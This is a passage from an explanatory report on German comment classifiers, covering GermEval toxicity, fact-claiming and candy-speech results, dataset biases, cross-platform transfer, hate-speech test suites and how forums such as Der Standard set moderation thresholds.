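| Calls to action | 9.1% | 89.56 | 47.6 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | criticism 11.6%, agitation 0.9%, subversive 0.3%, none 87.2% | 71.63 | 23.3 |
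| Violence | call to violence 1.2%, other 0.8%, support 0.6%, own readiness 0.5%, glorification 0.2%, none 96.8% | 54.84 | 16.4 |
| Defamation | 12.7% | 83.02 | 46.6 |

The 2025 shares come from the test data, but the 2026 shares come from the training data because the 2026 test labels are secret. All scores are macro-F1 except the one for candy speech, which is F1 for the positive class alone.

The tweets in the 2025 harmful-content task date mostly from December 2014 to July 2016. Each of 88 students and research assistants labelled about 500 of them. The organisers had too few examples of the rarest classes, so they added tweets from two other German collections. This raised the number of tweets labelled as agitation from 49 to 447, so about nine in ten came from the other collections. A classifier could therefore have gained part of its score by detecting which collection a tweet came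 from. Felser and colleagues note that the data for this task contain more hashtags and mentions than the data for the other two tasks.

Only the scores for calls to action are close to comparable between 2025 and 2026. The test set for that task has 2,982 tweets in both years, so the organisers may have reused it. If they did, the best score rose by 2.6 points on the same tweets, while the training data more than doubled, from 6,840 to 15,839 tweets. The two scores for attacks on the democratic order are similar, but agitation was much rarer in 2026. For violence, the score fell from 86.76 to 54.84 after the task changed from deciding whether a tweet expressed a worrying attitude to violence to choosing among six classes.

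The violence score of 2026 is also very sensitive to chance. If tweets that glorify violence are as rare in the test set as in the training data, the test set contains about seven of them, and they determine a sixth of the macro-F1. A classifier that finds one of the seven, with no false alarms in that class, scores about four points more than one that finds none. The six versions of the system that Steigerwald and colleagues submitted scored within 4.5 points of each other on this task. The version that scored best in their cross-validation, with 66.25, got only 51.10 on the hidden test.

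### Why the new scores don't compare with those of 2021

The newer scores of nearly 90 are for different tasks than the 2021 score of 72, and several features of the newer data affect them, so the increase doesn't by itself show that classifiers have improved.

The 2021 organisers tested on comments from a later year, about other editions of the show. Felser and colleagues instead split their tweets at random, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. The original sample consisted of 54 posts and the comments on them, so the training and test sets contained comments from the same discussions. For calls to action, they left out tweets that had no majority label or that most annotators felt unable to judge, which reduced the number from 11,551 to 9,822. Many of the excluded tweets were presumably hard to classify. Agreement on the remaining tweets was still modest, with a Fleiss kappa (a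 chance-corrected measure for several annotators) of 0.39.

Class frequencies push the scores in the other direction. Suppose the best toxic classifier of 2021 had the same error rates on a test set with as few positives as the calls to action. It would still find 55% of them and wrongly flag 14% of the other tweets, but most of its flags would now be wrong. Its macro-F1, calculated in the usual way, would fall from 71.2 to 64.3. The winners of 2025 scored far higher than that despite the rarity of what they were looking for. They really did separate calls to action from other tweets much better than anyone separated toxic from non-toxic comments in 2021. This may be largely because a call to action often contains an imperative, while sarcasm has no such marker. (Calls without one also caused trouble in 2025. Felser and colleagues cite a tweet that merely states that nobody in the terrorist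 organisation IS is to survive.)

The formula also changed. In 2025, the organisers' baseline for calls to action had an average precision of 59.88 and an average recall of 74.75. The 2021 formula would give a score of 66.49, but Felser and colleagues list 59.13, the average of the two class F1 scores. The difference between the formulas is less than a point among the leading runs, but it is large for TUW-Inf's engaging run.

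Candy speech looks like the natural successor to the engaging label, since both are meant to identify comments worth encouraging. Clausen and colleagues took the comments from 16 YouTube videos, and two annotators with a linguistic background labelled them. The winning classifier found 3,263 of the 3,807 comments with candy speech in the test set and wrongly flagged 258 others. Its F1 for the positive class was 89.06. The comparable score for the best engaging run of 2021 is 53.7, not 69.98.

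Even on the same measure, the gap mostly reflects what the classifiers had to find. A program can find much candy speech by recognising praise, such as "gute review !!", one of Clausen and colleagues' examples. To recognise an engaging comment, it often has to detect that someone is giving a reason. Praise for others also counts as engaging, but the 2021 annotators found it in only about 2% of comments.

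The test was demanding in that its comments came from five videos that didn't appear in the training data. The winning system, described in *AIxcellent Vibes at GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Candy Speech Detection* (Thelen, Blaneck and colleagues, 2025), had an F1 of 0.913 in cross-validation, which fell only to 0.891 in the test. It used a single multilingual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, trained to mark the exact words that express praise or support. A comment counted as candy speech if the model marked anything in it.

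In cross-validation, this method also improved GBERT, from 0.887 when it was trained on one label per comment to 0.903 when it was trained to mark words. The two versions also differed in some other training settings, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Thelen and colleagues suspect that the more detailed labels gave the model more to learn from. If they are right, a classifier for engaging comments might improve if trained on the passages that contain an argument or a proposal, but the 2021 dataset only records whether each label applies to a comment as a whole.

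## What does a fact-claiming flag tell a moderator?

A fact-claiming flag means that a comment probably contains a claim that someone could check. The moderator still has to decide whether the claim is worth checking and find out whether it is true.

Böck, Liakhovets and colleagues (2021), in *AIT FHSTP at GermEval 2021*, quote a viewer who tells others to stop picking on football, since "Bei allem Sportarten sind wieder Zuschauer erlaubt" (spectators are allowed again at all sports), provided there is a hygiene plan. Dealing with this comment involves four separate tasks:

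| Task | Question | The football comment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | Does the comment assert something open to proof? | Yes, that all sports may admit spectators |
| Check-worthiness | Does the claim matter enough to spend time on? | Probably, since readers might act on it during a pandemic |
| Finding evidence | What would settle it? | The coronavirus rules for the place and date in question |
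| Verification | Is it true? | Possibly in one federal state and not in another |

GermEval 2021 covers only the first task, so the football comment would have the fact-claiming label even if its claim were false. Another comment with the label, from *Data Science Kitchen at GermEval 2021*, complains that people in the EU and the USA have a much larger carbon footprint than Africans or Indians, which is true per head.

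Gémes and Recski masked all numbers before training their competing system, so it could not have distinguished a true statistic from an invented one. One viewer wrote "97% der deutschen sind weder infiziert, noch krank!" (97% of Germans are neither infected nor ill!). The classifier would have received the same text if the figure had been 57%.

Researchers have also tested LLMs on the later tasks. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), the best models had a macro-F1 above 80% at recognising which existing fact-checks are relevant to a post. This saves work when a rumour is repeated, but it doesn't help with a new claim. For verification, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports an error rate of 17.1% for GPT-3.5 on German claims. That model is several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. GPT-3.5 also made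 more mistakes on claims that were partly true or misleading, as the football comment may well be.

### 407 comments for the checker

Risch and colleagues received 31 runs from eleven teams for the fact-claiming label. The best run, from FHAC, had a macro-F1 of 76.26. The median score was 72.55, and always guessing the majority class scores 40.03. The best and median scores are higher than those for toxic and engaging comments.

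The test set has 314 fact-claiming comments and 630 others. The published averages for the best run fit 251 claims found, 63 missed, 156 other comments wrongly flagged and 474 rightly passed. These counts are again a reconstruction, and the check works as before:

| | Fact-claiming | Other | Average | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 251 ÷ 407 = 61.67 | 474 ÷ 537 = 88.27 | 74.97 | 74.97 |
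| Recall | 251 ÷ 314 = 79.94 | 474 ÷ 630 = 75.24 | 77.59 | 77.59 |

The classifier would send 407 of 944 comments, or 43%, to a checker. This narrows the search, because the flagged comments contain 251 claims, compared with about 135 in a random sample of the same size. Skipping the 537 unflagged comments would also save about 2.7 hours of reading, at the 18 seconds per comment that the *Rheinische Post* researchers measured.

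But reading is the quick part of fact-checking. The checker still has to research the claims in 251 comments, and each comment could take far longer than 18 seconds. A better classifier wouldn't help much, because the queue is long mainly because people often assert facts. Even a perfect classifier would flag 314 comments, a third of the total.

A forum can choose a shorter queue, at a price. The following counts are reconstructions too:

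| Run | Macro-F1 | Flagged | Claims found | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHAC | 76.26 | 407 | 251 | 156 |
| ur-iw-hnt | 76.02 | 256 | 188 | 68 |
| TUW-Inf, cautious version | 68.80 | 63 | 59 | 4 |

The runner-up, ur-iw-hnt, scored only 0.24 points less than FHAC. It flagged more than a third fewer comments but missed twice as many claims. TUW-Inf, the team of Gémes and Recski, made its cautious version by stopping BERT's training after one pass through the data, when precision on their validation comments was highest. Nearly all its flags were right, but it missed four claims in five. The team's standard version, trained for five passes, had 71.0% recall and 58.5% precision.

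### What gives a claim away?

The transformers learn their own cues, and none of the teams measured which ones mattered. Three teams did choose cues by hand, which at least shows what can work. Schaefer and Stede gave a conventional classifier twelve measurements of each comment, including its length, its sentiment and the shares of commas, question marks, modal verbs, first-person pronouns, citations and capitalized words, which in German include all nouns. Without using the words themselves, the classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.693 on the competition's test set. A classifier that used only the individual words scored 0.654, and their fine-tuned BERT scored 0.736.

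On comments held out from the training data, the words and the twelve measurements scored almost the same, at 0.705 and 0.704. The score for the words fell more on the test set, probably because its comments concern other editions of the show, whereas people who assert facts may write longer comments on any topic.

The Data Science Kitchen team counted characters, links, exclamation marks, emojis and 17 kinds of language mistake, added these counts to vectors from a German BERT, and scored 72.55. Gémes and Recski used a rule that flags a comment as fact-claiming if it contains a link and other text. The rule was right for 18 of the 20 test comments it flagged, but those 18 are under 6% of the fact-claiming comments, so most people who make claims on Facebook evidently don't link to a source.

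None of the three teams included numbers among its hand-made cues, though they look like an obvious one. Some of the cues the transformers use survive translation. In *ur-iw-hnt at GermEval 2021* (Tran and Kruschwitz, 2021), the best single model on all three labels was BERTweet, an English model given machine translations of the German comments.

### Sarcasm, questions and missing threads

Böck and colleagues trained three different transformers. All three were right on 560 test comments and all three were wrong on 107, or 11%. The football comment, which a checker would want to see, is one of the 107. It contains no number, link or source, and it opens with an appeal rather than a statement, which may be why the models missed it.

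Another of the 107 predicts that Biden will win, corona will go away, America will get rich and everyone will get work, and the world will be beautiful. The annotators didn't label it fact-claiming, but all three models did. It reads like mockery of Biden's supporters. Each clause is phrased as a plain statement, so a model has to detect the tone, or at least identify the clauses as forecasts that nobody can check yet. Sarcasm can also hide a claim. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) found that models tended to miss sarcastic or implicit claims in the informal posts in *MultiCW*, a collection of texts in 16 languages.

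Questions cause a similar problem. One viewer asks, "Sie wissen schon dass" (you do know that), and goes on to say that something will kill many unprotected people. Despite the question mark, the writer is asserting the second half. A classifier that has learned to associate question marks with comments that make no claims could miss it.

The flag can also mark opinions phrased as facts. One comment says that Germany is staying out of a conflict because it hasn't yet cleared up its last intervention, in Ukraine. The annotators and all three models labelled this comment fact-claiming, but it is hard to say what a fact-checker should do with it. A fact-checker can look up whether Germany intervened, but the claim is about the government's motive, and the evidence for that would be statements the writer may not believe. The guidelines require a truth claim "accessible for proof" but leave the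 annotator to decide how accessible the proof must be.

Some comments make a claim only in combination with another comment. "@USER das ist leider auch wahr" (unfortunately that's true as well) endorses a statement that isn't in the classifier's input. Unlike the teams in the competition, a forum would have the thread, so its software could also pass the earlier comment to the classifier. Whoever checks the claim will need that comment anyway.

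Even a self-contained claim can span several sentences, as Tran and Kruschwitz also mention. In the football comment, the condition about the hygiene plan is in a separate sentence. A program that extracted only the sentence about spectators would give the checker a broader claim than the viewer made.

### Is it worth checking?

The best-known collection for the second task is ClaimBuster, which contains 23,533 sentences spoken by candidates in US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. Its annotators, mostly students, sorted them into three classes. Böck and colleagues report that about 66% are non-factual, 10% are factual but unimportant and 24% are factual and worth checking. The gold label for "I was in the Senate before I became secretary of state" is factual but not worth checking. GermEval's annotators would have had to label it fact-claiming.

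Detecting factual claims is easy to confuse with detecting important ones. Böck and colleagues added 1,032 expert-labelled ClaimBuster sentences, in English and in German translation, to the training data for one of their models. To fit GermEval's two classes, they grouped unimportant factual statements with non-factual ones. Such statements therefore counted as fact-claiming in the German comments but not in the ClaimBuster sentences. The model scored 72.84, lower than the 74.62 of their German model without the extra data. The two models also differ in other ways, so the conflicting labels may not explain the lower score.

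Participants in the CheckThat! competitions, which began in 2018, also identify which claims deserve checking. Later steps are separate tasks, such as the 2021 task of finding claims that somebody had already checked. The 2024 task on check-worthiness covered Arabic, Dutch, English and Spanish, but not German.

Deciding which claims are worth checking is partly an editorial judgment. Hyben and colleagues count a claim as check-worthy if it has consequences for society, is controversial, could influence people or comes from somebody influential. They exclude trivial claims, common knowledge and claims that would do little harm if false, so "It rained in Paris yesterday" and "The Earth orbits the Sun" don't qualify, although both can be checked. Editors could still disagree about the carbon footprint comment, which could be considered common knowledge or a controversial claim about climate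 policy.

Some systems rank claims instead of answering yes or no, which suits a fact-checker who has time to check only ten. A forum could also sort comments by GermEval's fact-claiming score, but the ranking would be different because the score measures how likely a comment is to contain a claim. Data Science Kitchen's scores measured this fairly well, with an average gap of only 3.5 percentage points between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A comment mentioning when the programme started could still rank above one with an invented vaccine death, because the first more plainly contains a claim.

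### Newer models, and German data with a flaw

On MultiCW, two fine-tuned multilingual transformers classified about 92% of all texts correctly, and 96% to 98% of those in the Western European languages, including German. The best of 15 LLMs, prompted without examples, classified 79% of all texts correctly.

The German figure probably overstates how well the models detect check-worthy texts. Hyben and colleagues had no German examples of texts that aren't check-worthy, so they machine-translated informal ones from English and took formal ones from Wikipedia. The check-worthy texts came from German posts and fact-checking articles. A model could therefore score well by distinguishing translated from original German, or encyclopedia entries from fact-checks, without judging whether a text contains anything worth checking. In Arabic, where the informal texts of both kinds came from existing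 collections, the same models reached only 80% to 81%. The gap fits this explanation, though Arabic may be harder for other reasons.

The LLMs in that comparison are also old by now. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, tested newer ones on English data, with six examples in the prompt. Their scale has six levels, from society-wide claims with figures or studies behind them at the top, through personal stories, to statements that aren't worth checking at all. This table gives F1 for the check-worthy class alone:

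| Model | ClaimBuster, 2016 debates | CheckThat! 2024, English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 0.631 | 0.761 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.505 | 0.547 |

The fine-tuned model is one that a fact-checking company actually uses, and both LLMs beat it clearly. The company doesn't want to run an LLM on every claim, however, because of the cost and the delay. So Amatya and colleagues looked for a way to correct cheaper models. For each new claim, they find the most similar claims that people have already labelled, work out how far the model's scores for those were off, and add the average error to the new score:

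corrected score = model's score + average of (gold label − model's score) over the similar claims

Suppose a model gives a new claim a score of 0.3. It gave three similar claims scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and their gold labels are 1, 1 and 0. The errors are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.3, which average 0.37. Adding this average to the new claim's score gives 0.67, so the claim goes to a checker. Correcting scores with ten similar claims raised the fine-tuned model's F1, weighted by class size, from 0.789 to 0.820 on ClaimBuster and from 0.754 to 0.837 on CheckThat!. The correction can also introduce errors. In a test with a small LLM, it removed a correct flag from a claim about the Middle East and prices.

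The method is useful for a forum because editors can change what counts as worth checking by relabelling examples, without retraining the model. It should work in German too, but Amatya and colleagues tested it only on English.

### The coarse flag as a first filter

The best argument for GermEval's broad label is that it lets editors decide which claims to check. Their priorities change with the news, while the criteria for whether a comment asserts a fact stay much the same. A forum could use a classifier that needs little compute to find claims, then send only those to an LLM or a person who knows the current priorities. With FHAC's classifier, the second stage would handle 407 comments instead of 944.

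The argument against this filter is that it loses too many claims. It discards a fifth of them before anyone has considered how important they are, and the second stage can't recover them. Lowering the threshold would keep more claims, but the filter already passes 43% of comments and would soon pass most. A forum with a few hundred comments a day could probably afford to have an LLM judge all of them for check-worthiness. The filter makes more sense for a large platform, where halving the number of LLM calls saves a significant amount of money.

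In either case, the flag should stay inside the moderation software. If a forum showed it to readers as "needs fact-checking", the label would cast doubt on the carbon footprint comment, which is true, and leave the football comment unmarked.

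## Do the scores hold on other topics, platforms and dates?

Classifiers usually score lower on comments that differ from their training data. The size of the drop depends on the label and on whether the new comments differ in date, topic, platform or labelling rules. Researchers can rarely change only one of these four at a time.

### From 2019 to 2020

Bornheim and colleagues' results give the clearest view of what a later date does. Before the competition they cross-validated their models on five random parts of the 2019 comments. The organisers then scored the final ensembles on the comments from late 2020. In each cell of this table, the first F1 is from cross-validation and the second from the later test:

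| Ensemble | Toxic | Engaging | Fact-claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBERT and GELECTRA, all labels in one model | 0.726 → 0.716 | 0.780 → 0.699 | 0.784 → 0.763 |
| GBERT and GELECTRA, one model per label | 0.736 → 0.717 | 0.782 → 0.697 | 0.787 → 0.768 |
| GELECTRA only, all labels in one model | 0.730 → 0.713 | 0.782 → 0.690 | 0.784 → 0.748 |

In every design, the final ensembles scored eight or nine points lower on engaging comments than in cross-validation, and one to four points lower on the other two labels. The final ensembles had 400, 60 and 200 models instead of 50 each, and Bornheim and colleagues trained them on all the 2019 comments instead of four fifths of them. Both differences should have helped the later scores, so they can't explain the drop. Chance is an unlikely explanation too, because the engaging score varied by only about 0.015 between the five parts used in cross-validation.

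The thresholds aren't to blame either, because the models with one label each, which needed no tuning, lost just as much.

That leaves two plausible explanations. One is that the models partly recognised topics. This helps in cross-validation, where comments on the same programme end up in both the training and test data, but not a year later. The other is that engaging comments changed or the new annotators judged them differently. The overall share of engaging comments hardly changed, but proposals became more common and personal experience rarer.

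A test that held out whole editions of the show within 2019 would help separate the two possible causes. If the engaging score also fell in that test, topics would be the more likely cause. Outsiders can't easily run this test because the released file doesn't record which edition each comment belongs to.

### Five German datasets

Wich, Räther and Groh (2021), in *German Abusive Language Dataset with Focus on COVID-19*, trained the same model, the smaller version of GBERT, on each of five German datasets and tested it on all five. Their own dataset has 4,960 tweets about the pandemic. The others come from GermEval 2018 and 2019 and from HASOC, a multilingual series of competitions on hate speech. The scores are macro-F1:

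| Trained on | COVID-19 | GermEval 2018 | GermEval 2019 | HASOC 2019 | HASOC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | **82.9** | 72.8 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| GermEval 2018 | 73.4 | **76.9** | 74.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| GermEval 2019 | 73.3 | 75.2 | **75.3** | 62.5 | 73.0 |
| HASOC 2019 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 63.9 | **66.4** | 64.6 |
| HASOC 2020 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 53.1 | 48.6 | **80.5** |

On the pandemic tweets, the two GermEval models scored more than nine points below the model trained on such tweets. Wich and colleagues conclude that abuse about COVID-19 differs from earlier abuse. That is probably true of some of the vocabulary, but the pandemic model scored 76.7 on the GermEval tweets of 2019, slightly better than the model trained on them. If abuse had changed a great deal, the pandemic model should have scored lower on the older tweets. Perhaps the pandemic tweets are easier to classify after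 some training on similar ones, since the researchers collected them through three accounts known for misinformation and a list of keywords.

Labelling rules seem to matter at least as much as dates. The two GermEval datasets share guidelines and a platform, and a model trained on one lost at most about two points when tested on the other. The HASOC 2020 model had the second-highest score on its own test data but by far the lowest on the other datasets. Forums therefore can't tell from a classifier's good score on its own test data whether it will work on their comments.

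### From one newspaper to another

A classifier can fail even when it is only moved from one newspaper's comments to another's. Assenmacher and colleagues trained GBERT on comments from the *Rheinische Post* and tested it on posts from *Der Standard*, then did the reverse. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so if it is low, no threshold would separate the comments well.

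The model trained on crowd workers' votes, which counted a comment as abusive if at least two workers objected, reached 0.889 on other *Rheinische Post* comments but only 0.65 on *Der Standard*. There, it gave the acceptable post the higher score in about a third of pairs of one abusive and one acceptable post. The model trained on *Der Standard* predicted the *Rheinische Post* moderators' decisions little better than chance.

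Assenmacher and colleagues attribute the second result to having only 1,060 usable posts for training. But the *Rheinische Post* model had learned from thousands of abusive comments, so a shortage of data can't explain its score of 0.65. The two newspapers have different rules, topics and readers, and one of them is Austrian. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

### When the topic or the author gives the answer away

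A classifier can score well without learning much about abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) explain how this happens in *Detection of Abusive Language*, using English datasets. Only about 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample would contain very few examples. Researchers therefore often search for topics that attract abuse, and the classifier can then use the topic's words as clues that a comment is abusive.

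In one widely used set of 16,165 tweets, many of the sexist tweets are about women as football commentators, and the words most closely associated with abuse include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on this set and tested it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 such topic words from the data lowered the classifier's F1 on the original tweets from 80.5 to 74.7.

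Besides this topic bias, the dataset has author bias, since a classifier can do well by recognising the few users who wrote most of its abusive tweets. The classifier trained on this dataset scored only between 53.0 and 61.7 on five others. A classifier trained on a much less selective sample of Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on a similarly broad sample of tweets, but those two datasets also contain more open abuse, which is easier to recognise anywhere.

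The classifier in these experiments is much simpler than GBERT, but the HASOC 2020 results suggest that transformers have the same problem. German data also contain such clues. For example, Gémes and Recski had to delete "Hamburg" from their list of toxic words.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest looking through the words most closely associated with each label and adding random texts that contain the suspicious ones. For a talk show that had just covered Hamburg, this would mean adding ordinary comments about the city. They also suggest limiting the number of texts per author.

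### Politically one-sided training data

The choice of inoffensive examples also affects the score. Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, kept the 5,147 offensive tweets from GermEval 2018 and 2019 but replaced the 10,420 inoffensive ones. They took the replacements from a left-wing Twitter network, a right-wing one or a politically neutral sample, and matched them by topic to the original tweets. The F1 was 84.8 with neutral tweets, 83.1 with left-wing ones and 78.7 with right-wing ones.

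Two tweets show how the left-wing and right-wing classifiers can go wrong. The first, which GermEval's annotators labelled offensive, mocks "Gutmenschen" (do-gooders), a term the right uses to disparage opponents. The neutral and left-wing classifiers scored it 0.53 and 0.54, but the right-wing one scored it 0.09. The second tweet says that Merkel would have been out of office long ago if the people could elect the chancellor directly. It is inoffensive, but the left-wing classifier scored it 0.96, while the neutral one scored it 0.35 and the right-wing one 0.10. The word "Kanzler" (chancellor) never appeared in the left-wing network's tweets, so the left-wing classifier's training data contained it only in offensive tweets.

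The lower score for the right-wing data doesn't prove that such data do more harm. The researchers assumed the replacement tweets were inoffensive because members of the network had tolerated them, but nobody checked. They also point out that much of the offensive material may be right-wing, which would make it harder to tell apart from other right-wing tweets. The classifier was a small neural network without pretraining, and a transformer pretrained on a lot of German text would probably depend less on whether "Kanzler" appears in the training data. Still, if a forum's regulars mostly lean one way, its published comments are probably a skewed sample of acceptable speech.

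### One difficulty per sentence

Real comments mix many difficulties, so a classifier's mistake rarely shows which one caused it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) tests these difficulties separately. Native speakers of ten languages wrote short sentences that each test one ability, most of them from templates with a gap for the name of a group. The German part has 3,645 sentences, about 70% of them hateful, in 27 categories. It covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Jews and refugees.

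The table gives the percentage of German sentences that each of three models classified correctly. The first is a multilingual transformer that Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese only. The second is GELECTRA, fine-tuned on German tweets and newspaper comments. The third is GELECTRA with additional training on GAHD, a collection of difficult German examples described below.

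| What the sentence does | No German hate speech data | German data | German data and GAHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | | | |
| Dehumanises a group | 94.3 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Threatens directly | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Disparages by implication | 63.4 | 74.5 | 90.4 |
| Negates something positive | 70.0 | 82.9 | 94.3 |
| **Not hateful** | | | |
| Negates something hateful | 28.6 | 24.3 | 57.9 |
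| Mentions a group neutrally | 67.9 | 35.7 | 94.3 |
| Says something positive about a group | 59.0 | 24.3 | 77.2 |
| Quotes hate in order to reject it | 31.6 | 29.0 | 70.3 |
| Abuses an unprotected group, such as a profession | 33.8 | 61.5 | 95.3 |

Before the extra training, both models recognised most open hatred but often flagged harmless sentences as hateful. They misclassified about 70% of sentences that quoted a hateful remark to object to it. A forum that hid flagged comments would therefore hide many replies that challenge hatred.

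The results for group names are the strangest. GELECTRA, which was trained on German hate speech data, did much worse on neutral and positive sentences than the model that had seen none. The two models differ in other ways, but GELECTRA may well have learned from the German data that mentioning a group is in itself a sign of hatred. That would be another case of topic bias. Bertram, Schäfer and Mandl (2023) also note in *German Hate Speech Datasets* that such collections are biased towards certain identity terms.

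These percentages don't translate directly into error rates in a forum. Röttger and colleagues say that the test finds specific weaknesses and can't replace a test on real posts. The test also defines hate more narrowly than GermEval defines toxicity. It counts "Ich kann Politiker wie dich wirklich nicht ausstehen" (I really can't stand politicians like you) as not hateful because politicians aren't a protected group, but a GermEval annotator could reasonably call it an insult.

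### Examples collected because they are hard

GAHD has 10,996 German examples, 42.4% of them hateful. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, 2024) gathered them in four rounds by looking for texts that GELECTRA misclassified, and retrained the model after each round.

| Round | Source of the examples | Number | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
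| 1 | Annotators made up their own | 2,175 | 46% |
| 2 | Mostly English examples, translated by machine and checked | 4,134 | 74% |
| 3 | Newspaper sentences that the model had flagged | 3,227 | 1.5% |
| 4 | Mostly earlier examples, altered to reverse the label | 1,460 | 39% |

In the first round, the annotators fooled the model with 41.3% of their attempts. The third round better reflects everyday use because nobody was trying to fool the model. It read a million sentences from German news articles and flagged 8,056 as hate speech. The annotators reviewed the flags with the highest scores first, and only 48 of the 3,227 sentences in the final dataset were hateful. One of the non-hateful sentences was a report that the army had dismissed a conscript over a remark about a Turkish roommate. So a high score can mean very little on texts unlike the training data, even though the model flagged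 fewer than 1% of the sentences.

On GAHD's test examples, the extra training raised GELECTRA's macro-F1 from 0.623 to 0.822. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the examples because they could fool this model, and then trained it on similar ones. The improvement on HateCheck is better evidence, since other people wrote those sentences. Accuracy there rose from 76.8% to 89.0%, while scores on the original tweets and newspaper comments fell only slightly.

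GPT-4 scored 0.833 with five examples in the prompt, and OpenAI's ready-made moderation service scored 0.695. These scores are out of date because today's LLMs are far more capable, but newer models may still make some of the same mistakes. All the LLMs in the comparison raised false alarms on the same 30 test texts, with and without examples in the prompt. Many of these texts were replies to hate speech or reports about hate crimes.

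### Retraining on a forum's own comments

Training the classifier on the forum's own comments helps. On the pandemic tweets, no model trained on another dataset scored above 73.4, while one trained on 3,485 labelled pandemic tweets scored 82.9. Retraining can teach a classifier the forum's topics and vocabulary and, if the labels follow the forum's rules, what they forbid.

Other datasets are still useful for preliminary training. Calizzano and colleagues first trained a multilingual transformer on 12 hate speech datasets in nine languages, then on the GermEval comments. This raised its score for toxic comments from 0.641 to 0.679. Adding machine-labelled comments from the Facebook pages of other German political programmes raised it to 0.690.

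Retraining a classifier can't make up for information missing from its input. GBERT was trained on thousands of decisions by *Rheinische Post* moderators, yet it reached an AUROC of only 0.791 on further decisions by the same newsroom. Part of the reason may be that the moderators knew particular accounts.

The choice of comments for retraining also matters. A classifier retrained only on the false alarms that moderators have corrected may miss more toxic comments. The third round of GAHD consists almost entirely of false alarms. When Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 of its examples to the original training data, accuracy on neutral mentions of groups rose from 36% to 81%, but accuracy on direct threats fell from 94% to 67%. With 800 examples drawn from all four rounds, overall accuracy on HateCheck rose by 9.8 points, compared with 12.2 points for the full training set of 7,701 examples.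 A small, varied selection is therefore more useful than a large number of mistakes of one kind. It should include toxic comments that the classifier missed, which moderators will find only if they also read some of the comments it didn't flag.

A forum's own data can also have author bias. One user wrote 1,666 of the 85,000 comments in the *Rheinische Post* collection, enough for a classifier to pick up that user's habits. For their pandemic dataset, Wich and colleagues ensured that no author appeared in both the training and the test data, and a forum can do the same. It should also test on comments written after the training period, and repeat the test every few months. From a random split of old comments, Bornheim and colleagues would have expected a score of 0.78 for engaging comments, but they got 0.70 on the next year's comments.

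## How do German forums use the classifiers' scores?

Scores affect a forum only once somebody decides what should happen to comments above a threshold. The software can hold such a comment back, move it up a review queue, delete it or warn its writer. It can also suggest a more prominent place on the page for comments that score high on the engaging label. A forum may need several thresholds, because a score that justifies a second look may be far too low to justify deletion.

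### What a mistake costs

Suppose p is the probability that a comment is toxic. Acting on the comment makes sense if p × the cost of a miss is greater than (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong flag. The two are equal at

threshold = cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, and 0.9 if a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss. The forum would flag the comment about the vaccination turbo, which has a toxic score of 0.56, for a moderator at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.9.

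| What the software does | Costliest error | Where the threshold belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the comment until a moderator has read it | Releasing a toxic comment unread | Low, as far as the staff can keep up |
| Moves it up the review queue | Ranking a toxic comment so low that nobody gets to it | Nowhere, since moderators read from the top until time runs out |
| Removes it without review | Removing an acceptable comment | Very high |
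| Asks the writer to reconsider | Warning so often that writers ignore it | Fairly high |
| Promotes it as engaging | Promoting an insult or a falsehood | High for the engaging score, with a low limit on the toxic score |

Forums often choose the first threshold based on how many moderators they have. If 1,000 comments arrive in a day and the staff can read 250, the forum has to set the threshold so that 250 comments score above it, even if the formula gives a different value.

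Warning a writer by mistake does less harm than deleting a comment by mistake, because the writer can still post the comment. But persistent abusers can also use the warnings to learn which wordings get through. Promoting comments requires both the engagement score and the toxicity score, because an engaging comment can also be toxic.

The formula requires a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A forum can check this by having its moderators label a few hundred comments from each range of scores.

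### Der Standard releases three quarters unread

The best-documented system in a German-language forum is Foromat, the in-house software of the newspaper *Der Standard*. KommAustria, the Austrian media regulator, described it in *KOA 16.600/24-009 Bescheid*, a decision on complaints from users whose posts or accounts the newspaper had removed. Foromat checks every post before publication, releases about 75% within seconds and sends the rest to moderators.

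The software first applies formal checks, such as whether the post is empty. It then estimates from the text how likely the post is to break the forum rules, a task it was trained on using the moderators' earlier decisions. It also calculates a kind of "karma" for each user from their published and deleted posts, and users with many deleted posts are more likely to have to wait. Moderators and editors can switch a discussion to full manual checking.

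This design avoids two weaknesses of the GermEval classifiers. Foromat learns the forum's own rules, which also forbid advertising, straying from the topic and publishing other people's personal data. It also takes into account the writer's record, which a classifier given only the text can't do. However, a user whose behaviour has improved may still have to wait longer than others.

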